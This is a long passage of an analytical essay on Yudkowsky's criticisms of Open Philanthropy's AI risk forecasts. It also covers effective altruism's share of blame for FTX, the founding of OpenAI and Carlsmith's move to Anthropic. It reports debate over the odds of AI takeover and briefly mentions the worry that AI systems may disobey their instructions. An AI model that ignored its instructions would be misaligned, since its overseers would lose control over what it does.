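6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

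Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. That figure is lower partly because Carlsmith thought there was a 35% chance that the technology would not be ready by 2070. If it was ready, his figures imply a risk of about 8%.

Yudkowsky called this a blatant case of the "multiple stage fallacy", his name for making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. He gives three reasons why such estimates come out too low. People forget that the later stages are probably easier in a world where the early ones have happened. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, and they overlook other routes to the same result. His standard example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

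Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and Carlsmith stated that his did. The charge is therefore that he didn't fully imagine those earlier stages when he chose the numbers, which is hard to prove from outside. The total is sensitive to those numbers, and would be 25% if stages three, four and five each had a probability of 80%.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. By then, one of Yudkowsky's two examples had crossed the line he would later draw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in the LessWrong thread that he had thought the low estimate "silly at the time". He believed that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants also put the risk higher than Carlsmith did.

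### Did the forecasts control the money?

The replies largely support Yudkowsky's account of what Open Philanthropy believed. Shah, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that in about 2020 its position was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin. Karnofsky's published timeline was longer. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a 2021 post on his personal blog, Cold Takes, gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. This matches Yudkowsky's recollection that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky, who like Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic, now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his old timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

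The claim about Oxford held up much less well. Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, not including Bostrom, drew curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing one another's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these was 2034, only 17 years after the exercise. MacAskill said that his own timelines had been wrong but that nobody should treat him as representative of Oxford. Yudkowsky had named him as a fair example of the group he had in mind.

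The eight researchers, all at one institute, were only part of Oxford effective altruism and didn't control Open Philanthropy's budget. They also seem to have kept their dates private, which fits another recollection in the LessWrong thread, from a commenter who had attended a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The commenter recalled that the speakers took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so openly would attract others to AI without persuading them of the danger. If this kind of silence was common, Yudkowsky could have had good reason to think that almost nobody in these circles shared his urgency.

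Shlegeris made the most direct challenge on funding, saying that much of Open Philanthropy's safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky's thresholds, because staff thought they could do the most good in those cases. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would not have been such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Shah agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy tried not to sway its grantees. When he worked at a research centre it funded, an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him their view on a question in case the grantees adopted it.

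So a funder whose median forecast is 30 years need not plan around that date. It may spend most of its money preparing for an earlier date that it thinks unlikely, just as a homeowner may insure against a fire that probably won't happen. Karnofsky made the same point about forecasting in general, comparing himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a share but not its exact future price. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy.

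Karnofsky is judging his own decisions, and both Shlegeris and Shah have worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. But the history of MIRI's grants also fits their account better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's would decide MIRI's chances of funding, yet Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

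The evidence on publicity is more mixed. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen published *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* on Marginal Revolution. In the email, Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, suggested that the world might be where it had been with COVID in early January 2020, and that it would be very bad if people like Cowen thought of transformative AI as remote until it arrived. That August Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Open Philanthropy was also preparing a report by Tom Davidson that implied faster progress than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021. These are real warnings, but none of them shows that, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy publicly backed a median of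 less than 30 years.

Yudkowsky accepted none of this as an answer. He said Karnofsky's range was no more helpful than the passenger's speech on the steamship. He replied to Shlegeris that researchers know what their funders want to hear, so a funder who thinks disaster is distant and unlikely will tend to get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris called this a poor model of how the staff thought, and asked whether the facts he had given had ever mattered to the claim Yudkowsky wanted contradicted. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money but his reply was about whether the money had done any good.

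He also cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. By his account, all of the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. One reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* contest likewise thought the winning essays would leave the funder less worried, and was told that it had no single view. The pattern is awkward for Open Philanthropy, but Yudkowsky had ruled out evidence from after ChatGPT's release because ChatGPT changed which opinions were respectable. The contest took place after that release, so he can't fairly use it against Open Philanthropy while refusing to credit the funder for what it did in the same period.

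Yudkowsky agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff had been "very earnest people" trying to find the truth, but he thought they had not realised how hard it was to keep their beliefs from drifting towards whatever pleased funders and friends. He had also suspected superforecasters of telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear about AI. When a commenter pointed out that the superforecasters had been even more sceptical of fast progress than Open Philanthropy, he moved somewhat towards thinking that they had simply been wrong. He was checking these facts for a full critique of effective altruism, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

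### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky has published far fewer numerical forecasts than Cotra, so his record is harder to score. The best-known comes from a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. These terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest after inflation. Somebody happy to borrow at that rate could have accepted them while thinking doom very unlikely, though people usually read the bet as giving even odds of doom by that date. Yudkowsky also wasn't entirely serious about the bet.

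He made his other well-known forecast in a post in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI, and that AGI would take "surprisingly" long to arrive. He added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in the autumn of 2028. This forecast was also partly a joke, and "a fair chance" is vague.

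One participant in the LessWrong discussion took the two remarks together to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could kill everyone, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied about 2056 for AI that could also run the economy alone afterwards. On this reckoning, Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra only if such AI arrives before 2037. The commenter put the chance of that at about 55%, and so considered Yudkowsky only very slightly ahead.

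Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. He argued that it is better to say "I don't know" than "a bunch of wrong stuff". His 2021 essay partly supports his account, because he declined to name a year in it. But he also acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, which is still a forecast, though a vague one. It was also much safer than Cotra's, since almost any date before 2050 would seem to confirm it.

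At least one of Yudkowsky's early forecasts has a clear result. Before ChatGPT's release, he put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16%, while Christiano put it at 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, though both men had thought it unlikely.

The same commenter complained that Yudkowsky had attacked long timelines much more often than short ones. Yudkowsky said he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He had disliked the title *AI 2027* because he thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025, but had kept quiet because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would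 probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky wrote back, "Noted as a possible error on my part."

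## What he said about the FTX collapse and about people who joined AI companies

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give away his fortune according to effective altruist principles. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund began making large grants to longtermist projects, including work on AI safety. That November FTX went bankrupt after passing customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud.

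Many effective altruists wondered how far they were to blame, and Yudkowsky told them to stop.

### The argument about Naomi Novik

Yudkowsky posted *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022) on the EA Forum five days after the bankruptcy, and began it with a parody. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had reviewed a fantasy novel by Naomi Novik on her blog that October. Ellison liked the message of the earlier books in the series, that a good person does the right thing even when it is hard and frightening. Yudkowsky concluded, with mock seriousness, that Novik had probably helped cause the misuse of customers' money. He added that if Novik sincerely tried to repay the customers out of her royalties, a friend would gently try to talk her out of it.

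He thought effective altruists were making the same mistake as this imaginary Novik. They knew about the money FTX had given to their causes but little about the rest of its business, so they overrated their own part in it. "You weren't that important," he told his readers. FTX had agreed to pay $210 million for naming rights to TSM, an e-sports organisation, and had given about $140 million to EA causes. The best account he had read of the collapse listed failed trading strategies, careless accounting, stimulants and reckless spending as causes, but not effective altruism. He added in the comments that Peter Singer would obviously have disapproved, and that it is unreasonable to blame people for something they never suggested and would have opposed. He held FTX alone at fault.

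The figures do not support him very well. FTX had promised to pay the $210 million over ten years, and less than a year and a half had passed. The $140 million was probably what FTX's foundation had already given away. Douglas Knight, who traced that figure in the comments, guessed that the Future Fund alone had promised $190 million and failed to deliver $90 million of it. FTX had therefore promised similar amounts to e-sports and to charity, and had probably paid the charities more. When another reader pointed out the difference between promises and payments, Yudkowsky replied, "Fair point."

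Better figures wouldn't have shown much about whether Bankman-Fried was sincere, because naming rights are advertising, and FTX could have bought them to earn more money for charity later. Yudkowsky answered that a sincerely committed altruist would have moved more money into the Future Fund while he still had it. His doubt about Bankman-Fried's sincerity seems reasonable. Many rich donors prefer to invest first and give later, but Bankman-Fried had told an interviewer that some causes were urgent.

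The spending also doesn't show how the business began. Milan Griffes, another commenter, quoted at length from a profile that Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, had published that September and then withdrawn. According to the profile, William MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried as a student to earn as much as he could and donate it. His first 15 hires at Alameda all came from EA circles, and Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, put up a good part of an early $50 million loan. Nishad Singh, one of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, said that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". The profile flattered a company Sequoia had invested in, and its writer got some details wrong. Richard Möhn, whom it described as a Japanese graduate student who had volunteered to help with Alameda's first trades, wrote in to say he was neither Japanese nor a graduate student and that Alameda had paid him by the hour.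 But nobody in the discussion disputed the claims about hiring and lending.

Effective altruists also gave Bankman-Fried credibility. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model of earning money to give it away, and the Sequoia writer cited his ethics as a reason to trust him with savings. Yudkowsky thought customers cared more about FTX's claim to be the first properly audited exchange.

All of this makes effective altruism one of the causes of FTX, but something can be a cause without being at fault. As the commenter David Mathers pointed out, it isn't wrong to encourage someone to start a business for charity, or to help with a legal trade, and the profile gave no sign that the early helpers knew of any misconduct. Michael Plant replied to the essay's title by asking instead who *else* was at fault, a question to which "FTX" cannot be the answer. Yudkowsky later added a note saying that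 he had not meant to compare the size of EA's influence with Novik's, only to show what it looks like to claim too much responsibility. The note makes the essay easier to defend, but effective altruists can no longer learn from the essay how much responsibility they should claim.

### Whether the philosophy was to blame

Some readers suspected that the movement's ideas were more to blame than its members. Ryan Carey thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that Bankman-Fried had been deciding as a strict act utilitarian, someone who judges each action only by its consequences. There had been about ten frauds as large as FTX's in history, and Carey estimated that about one person in 50 million was such a utilitarian. He calculated that these utilitarians were about a million times more likely than other people to commit a fraud that large. Yudkowsky objected that every way of thinking would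 fail if the test were whether somebody *might* have been using it when they did wrong. Carey's calculation would also link giant frauds to any other rare trait of Bankman-Fried's, such as being a vegan who blogged about baseball statistics.

Ellison's testimony at the trial in October 2023 was better evidence. She said Bankman-Fried had called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. She was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had some reason to blame him, but her account is close to what Carey had suspected.

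Yudkowsky had already conceded a problem that concerned his own teaching as much as Singer's. He believes that a good enough reasoner can derive many ordinary moral rules from their consequences, so a superintelligence with good values would not need the rules. He wrote that some people who hear this decide that they too are clever enough to do without them. He called this "a severe problem" and wasn't sure how to handle it, since the point matters too much to alignment to keep secret.

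### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that most effective altruists could have done little about FTX but that he and some of the movement's leaders could have done more. He said so in a private chat with Yudkowsky, who was happy for him to publish it under the essay. Habryka had heard unconfirmed rumours, in confidence, that Bankman-Fried had done clearly illegal things. He told his team, under a promise of secrecy, to avoid doing business with FTX as far as possible. He also warned some people by email, but drafted other warnings that he never sent. He estimated that about 30% of his friends were also friends of FTX's leaders, which was unlikely to be true of Novik.

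Habryka doubted that anyone in the movement could have prevented the collapse. But he thought they could have kept so many people from relying on FTX's money, and kept its founder from becoming "a paragon of the EA community".

Yudkowsky replied that to him FTX had been "some weird distant people". He had asked Bankman-Fried for a long conversation and never got one. He asked whether anyone could realistically have acted, or only in the sense that he "could" have told the readers of HPMOR to buy bitcoin in 2010. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky, who knew nothing in particular, but it works poorly for people like Habryka, who had heard specific allegations about Bankman-Fried.

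One critic later accused Yudkowsky of trying to distance himself from the scandal, and of treating effective altruists like children by telling them they had no power over events. The essay gives some grounds for the first charge. Yudkowsky specified that Novik stood for Singer and "classical Givewell-style EA", not for himself, and he told Habryka that he did not think of Bankman-Fried as one of his people. A defender answered that many effective altruists torment themselves over harms they barely influenced, that it was kind to reassure them, and that Yudkowsky had encouraged Habryka to publish his objections. Yudkowsky had also volunteered that Ellison had started reading his latest novel, which would be odd to mention if he wanted to keep his distance.

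The essay offered little guidance to charities that were wondering whether to return FTX's money. The joke about Novik's royalties suggests that Yudkowsky thought guilt was a bad reason to pay anyone back. But Novik earned her royalties by selling books, while FTX's grantees received gifts that may have come from other people's savings.

### The founding of OpenAI

These figures exclude about $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies had invested in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI to put safety first. Yudkowsky has been far harder on people who start AI companies than he was on the friends of FTX.

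Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In October 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that the net impact of the founders' lives was their contribution to that harm, "plus a rounding error". A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* assumed he was at least half joking, but others who knew his manner thought he was completely serious.

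He complained that OpenAI had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and started a contest over who would have the technology. He expanded on this in a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, excerpted on the website Quotewise. He said that people had met to discuss the danger from AI (apparently at the 2015 conference that settled Karnofsky's doubts), and that OpenAI was the result. Its founders feared that a secret elite would get AI, but he thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it properly, so opening up and speeding up the research was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything".

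One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* described three ways OpenAI might have done the damage. It gave the field a second leading laboratory alongside DeepMind, and two are harder to coordinate than one. It encouraged the belief that researchers should share their work with everyone. It also published its findings on how language models improve with size, which attracted investors and rivals. The same person thought much of this would have happened eventually without OpenAI, so the main harm was lost time. Others doubted that the cooperation would have lasted, given how fast the technology moved and how large an advantage the leader could gain.

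In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky himself had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, calls it a myth that MIRI set off the AI boom. Yudkowsky could defend himself as he defended Singer, since he would plainly have opposed what Altman did. However, he had judged OpenAI's founders by what they caused, not by what they meant to do. By that standard, anyone who made AI sound important enough to build, including Yudkowsky, may share some of the responsibility.

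### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who now worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano had reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy the year before.

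Critics of the grant sometimes cite Yudkowsky's tweet, but he was writing about OpenAI's launch, more than a year before the grant. Someone can believe that OpenAI should never have existed and still think it sensible to buy a seat on its board once it did. An anonymous writer replying in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* calls it a misunderstanding that the grant helped create OpenAI. The writer says that Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy join but did not need it to, and that Karnofsky got the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admits that it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes.

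Yudkowsky's later comments make the grant look less important. In the discussion that followed his December 2025 attack on Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he wrote that the needle had "started at 'Dead' and stayed at 'Dead'" through everything Open Philanthropy or MIRI tried. If he is right, the grant cannot have done much harm. It is also hard to see how OpenAI's launch could have trashed humanity's chances, unless he has since decided that humanity already had none.

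### Why he thinks work on AI so easily does harm

He gave his general reason for distrusting work on AI in another recent comment on the EA Forum. He thinks that anyone who works on AI will affect the world more through that work than through anything else they do, and that the hard part is making that effect good. In his view, useless research does harm because it takes up attention. Somewhat useful research can also do harm if people exaggerate it and so feed "the hopium ecosystem", his name for people who seize on any sign of progress.

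This warning is for safety researchers, wherever they work, but it applies most strongly inside an AI company, which has a commercial interest in making its safety work sound reassuring. Yudkowsky did not single out Anthropic in that comment, but he and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, even if a careful company built it.

Bensinger has been more specific about Anthropic. In April 2026 he complained that much of effective altruism was in practice a "talent pipeline" for the company, and that Anthropic's public statements were far too calm for a company that thought its technology so dangerous. He also called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster. He still thought effective altruism had probably reduced the risk from AI overall, though he was highly uncertain.

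### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. Seven weeks later, Yudkowsky attacked Carlsmith's old risk estimate. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. The only good justification he saw for trying was that somebody else might build it anyway.

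He still believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading company can run safety research on the most advanced models, share evidence of danger, and push for regulation. He thought this outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and when he imagined a world without the company, he felt worse about it. He admitted that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was wary of any hope that required the company to accept crippling commercial losses. He also didn't think the question was decisive, because he knew people who seemed to be doing good inside organisations he considered much more likely to be harmful.

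Some advocates of a halt to AI development think safety-minded people should press for it from outside the companies. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but he also wanted progress on safety, since much of the point of a pause is to allow time for it. This is his clearest difference from Yudkowsky, who moved MIRI towards public warnings because he no longer expected the technical work to be finished in time.

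A more specific objection was that Carlsmith would be writing instructions for an AI that might ignore them. He accepted that most of the danger may come from disobedient systems. But an obedient one can also do terrible things if its instructions are badly chosen, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for. Carlsmith also thought good instructions could reduce other risks, such as people misusing AI to gain power.

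He had less to say about the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. He agreed that this was a real problem and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet", because the job suited him so well. To protect his independence, he had arranged to publish freely on everything except his work at the company. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. He recognised that social pressure and money might still influence him, and said he would quit if he decided the move was a mistake.

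Greg Colbourn, one of the first to respond, found it incredible that Carlsmith had written "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then joined the company. The essay could fairly be called uncomfortable, but Carlsmith was not contradicting himself. He was asking what one more person could add to a race already under way, and someone who thinks the race should stop can still believe that joining would make it a little safer.

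The effect of money is harder to dismiss. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said they had argued internally for commercially costly measures and hadn't noticed their finances influencing them. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Yudkowsky has said much the same about researchers who depend on Open Philanthropy, and it must be at least as true of people who own shares in their employer. He has also considered the problem in his own case, and once accepted a gift of cryptocurrency partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind.

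### The movement's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, its president. In an article in *Wired* that spring, she said she did not identify with effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation.

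Many effective altruists found this evasive. Askell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were among the first 70 people to sign Giving What We Can's pledge. Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest funders, had all invested in the company early. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. One employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, agreed that the quotations were misleading but suspected the journalist of picking the most damning ones. The employee also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists.

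Where Anthropic's money may go matters more than what the company calls itself. Its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and one participant in the 2025 argument guessed that shareholders sympathetic to the movement held $5 billion to $30 billion, or more. Another warned that charities hoping for some of this money might criticise Anthropic less or favour policies that suit it, and that outsiders would take their advice less seriously even if they did neither.

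MIRI also has ties to this circle, since Tallinn and Moskovitz are two of its largest donors. Their gifts may not have come from Anthropic shares, but Tallinn says his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal to invest would change little. He concedes that critics have a fair point if they judge his choice as a policy that other investors might share.
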